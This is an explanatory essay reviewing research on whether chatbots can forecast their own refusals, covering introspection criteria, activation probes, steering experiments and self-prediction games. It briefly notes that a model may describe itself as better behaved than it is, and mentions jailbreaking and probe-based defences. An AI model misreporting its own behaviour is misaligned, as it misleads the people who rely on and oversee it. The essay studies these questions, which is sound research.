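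The researchers also conceded some limits. One researcher distinguished noticing a current state, such as the start of a headache, from knowing a habit, such as being shy with strangers. A model may have no privileged access to its habits, because another model could reach the same conclusion from the same record. Refusing one request is more like a current state, while refusing a whole category of requests is more like a habit. The researchers also said they may have put the outside model at a disadvantage by asking what "you" would do when they meant a different model, but they had not tested this.

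Blandfort and Pawar suggest a related reason why training helps with some forecasts and not others. Training can connect a report to the properties of a single response because the computation that produces the response contains them, but no single computation contains a rate across many situations. They trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict what they had trained on, but the gains did not carry over broadly, and the training changed the behaviour the models were predicting.

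The type of question may also explain why another study disagrees with theirs. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than peer models do, and that they learn to do so without explicit training. It attributes this to the models' privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways.

Lindsey calls forecasts of one's own behaviour self-modelling, reserves "introspection" for access to internal states, and sets four criteria for it:

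- The report is accurate.
- It would change if the internal state changed.
- The model doesn't infer it from its own earlier output.
- The model represents the state internally as its own state before reporting it.

A chatbot that forecasts a refusal by simulating itself could meet the first three criteria without the fourth. It could also forecast by recognising requests that assistants refuse, through a mechanism separate from the one that makes it refuse them. Lindsey cites a similar case, in which the mechanism a model used to recognise whether it knew about someone seemed to be separate from the one that retrieved the facts.

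### Information that the model doesn't report

A model may also contain information about an upcoming refusal that it can't report when asked. Researchers can look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, told a model to refuse malicious requests and gave it malicious and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. They used a probe to predict whether the model would refuse, based on its activity at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. The probe made a forecast only when its confidence passed a threshold, set on separate data so that about 90% of the forecasts would be right. It made forecasts for 83% of the prompts, and more than 90% of those forecasts were right. According to the version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference, a warning system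 built on such probes reduced jailbreaking, in which users get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, by 91%.

General knowledge could explain this accuracy too, because the wording of a malicious prompt often reveals that it is malicious. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) measured how much a probe adds beyond the text. The test used 784 factual questions, many about events after the models' training data ended. When the models did not answer correctly, they either declined to answer or invented an answer. On those questions, Kazei compared the probe with the best of several classifiers that used only information about the question.

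The probe beat those classifiers by 16.3 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gap was 2.2 points, small enough to be noise. So for two of the three models, the model's activity contained information about the coming refusal that the classifiers could not get from the question. These were refusals for lack of knowledge, which may work differently from refusals to cause harm.

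Kazei also shifted Qwen's internal activity in the direction associated with refusal. The model then began its responses like refusals, but only about a third became real refusals. Forcing the opening word without changing the activity had the same result. Shifting the activity in the opposite direction turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the response opens, not the knowledge behind it.

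A probe that predicts a refusal from a model's internal activity doesn't show that the model could have predicted it. Researchers train the probe to read that activity, but the model may have no way to use it to answer questions about itself. Asking the model whether it would refuse a request also gives it a different input from the request itself, so the activity that comes before a real refusal may never occur.

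One way around this is to test whether a model can use information about itself without having to describe it. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* describes a game in which a model sees a multiple-choice question again, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, and must choose a different answer. It can't see the earlier answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. In a control version, the model is told only that its answer was lost.

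Several recent models changed their answers more often in the game than in the control. This may not be self-prediction, because a model that chose more randomly could also change more answers. The researchers could see the probabilities of four models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 did become less certain in the game, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 became more certain, which is evidence that those two weren't just choosing more randomly.

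### What a good forecast would show about an objection

Suppose a chatbot correctly predicts that it would refuse to write a mocking poem about a colleague. What we can conclude from this about its objection depends on how accurate its predictions are in further tests.

If the forecasts are accurate, a user can rely on them for similar requests, but their accuracy alone doesn't show where they came from. Someone who had read the developer's published rules might forecast just as well, and that person's accuracy would not be evidence of how the chatbot decides.

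Forecasts can beat the majority baseline only if they depend on something in the request. Sonnet 4's forecasts did so in Gondil's experiment, but a simple rule based on each request's harm level would have done about as well. A chatbot could get this result by predicting which requests assistants tend to refuse, without being able to predict whether it is stricter about mockery than other chatbots.

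If a chatbot predicted its own refusals better than an outsider that had studied the same examples, that would count against the general-knowledge explanation, especially if it also beat a closely related model. But its reason for refusing could still be shallow. If training had taught it to refuse any request containing the word "mocking", it could predict its refusals better than any outsider by simulating that reflex, and its privileged access would be to a reaction to one word.

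The developer might then train the chatbot to write mocking poems, without giving it any new training in forecasting. If it began to forecast that it would write them, its forecasts would depend on its current behaviour and not on a memorised description of its old behaviour. Guo and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind for refusals. But the forecasts would change in the same way whether the chatbot had found a reason to drop its objection or had only copied new examples.

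Evidence from inside the model could go further. If altering one internal pattern changed both the refusal and the forecast, the forecast would use part of the computation that produces the refusal. Guo and colleagues have evidence of this kind for hints in multiple-choice questions, but not for refusals. Even with such evidence for refusals, the shared part might be small. If it worked like the direction that Kazei found, it would control whether the response opens like a refusal, and any reason for refusing would lie elsewhere in the model.

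A chatbot could pass all these tests without showing why it refuses, or whether it considers the request or repeats a response learned by rote, because self-simulation would reproduce a rote refusal as accurately as a considered one.

Singh and colleagues suggest kinds of evidence that would help show what an internal state represents, and these can be adapted to refusals. Suppose researchers find a pattern that seems to represent "this would humiliate a real person". If it does, it should appear even when the request is in French or the humiliation involves no insulting words, but not when a fictional villain insults another character. It should also affect other decisions, such as which alternative the chatbot offers. A reflex triggered by the word "mocking" would probably fail these tests, though passing them would not prove that the chatbot had weighed anything.

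### What a poor forecast would show

A poor forecast is weak evidence that a chatbot's objection is empty. The chatbot may have misunderstood the question, as the untrained Qwen3-8B seems to have done when Guo and colleagues asked it about its refusals. It may rank requests well by how likely it is to refuse them but set the cutoff for predicting a refusal in the wrong place. It may describe itself as better behaved than it is. Or its internal activity may clearly indicate that it will refuse, even though the chatbot can't put this into words.

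People don't reliably predict their own behaviour either. Psychologists have found that they often invent explanations for what they do. Someone who speaks up when a colleague is mocked objects to the mockery, even if they had expected to stay silent.

The refusals themselves are better evidence of what a chatbot objects to. If it refused to write the poem in all ten runs, then wrote it in all ten after the user replaced "colleague" with "coworker", it would not have been objecting to humiliating a real person, even if it had predicted both results accurately.
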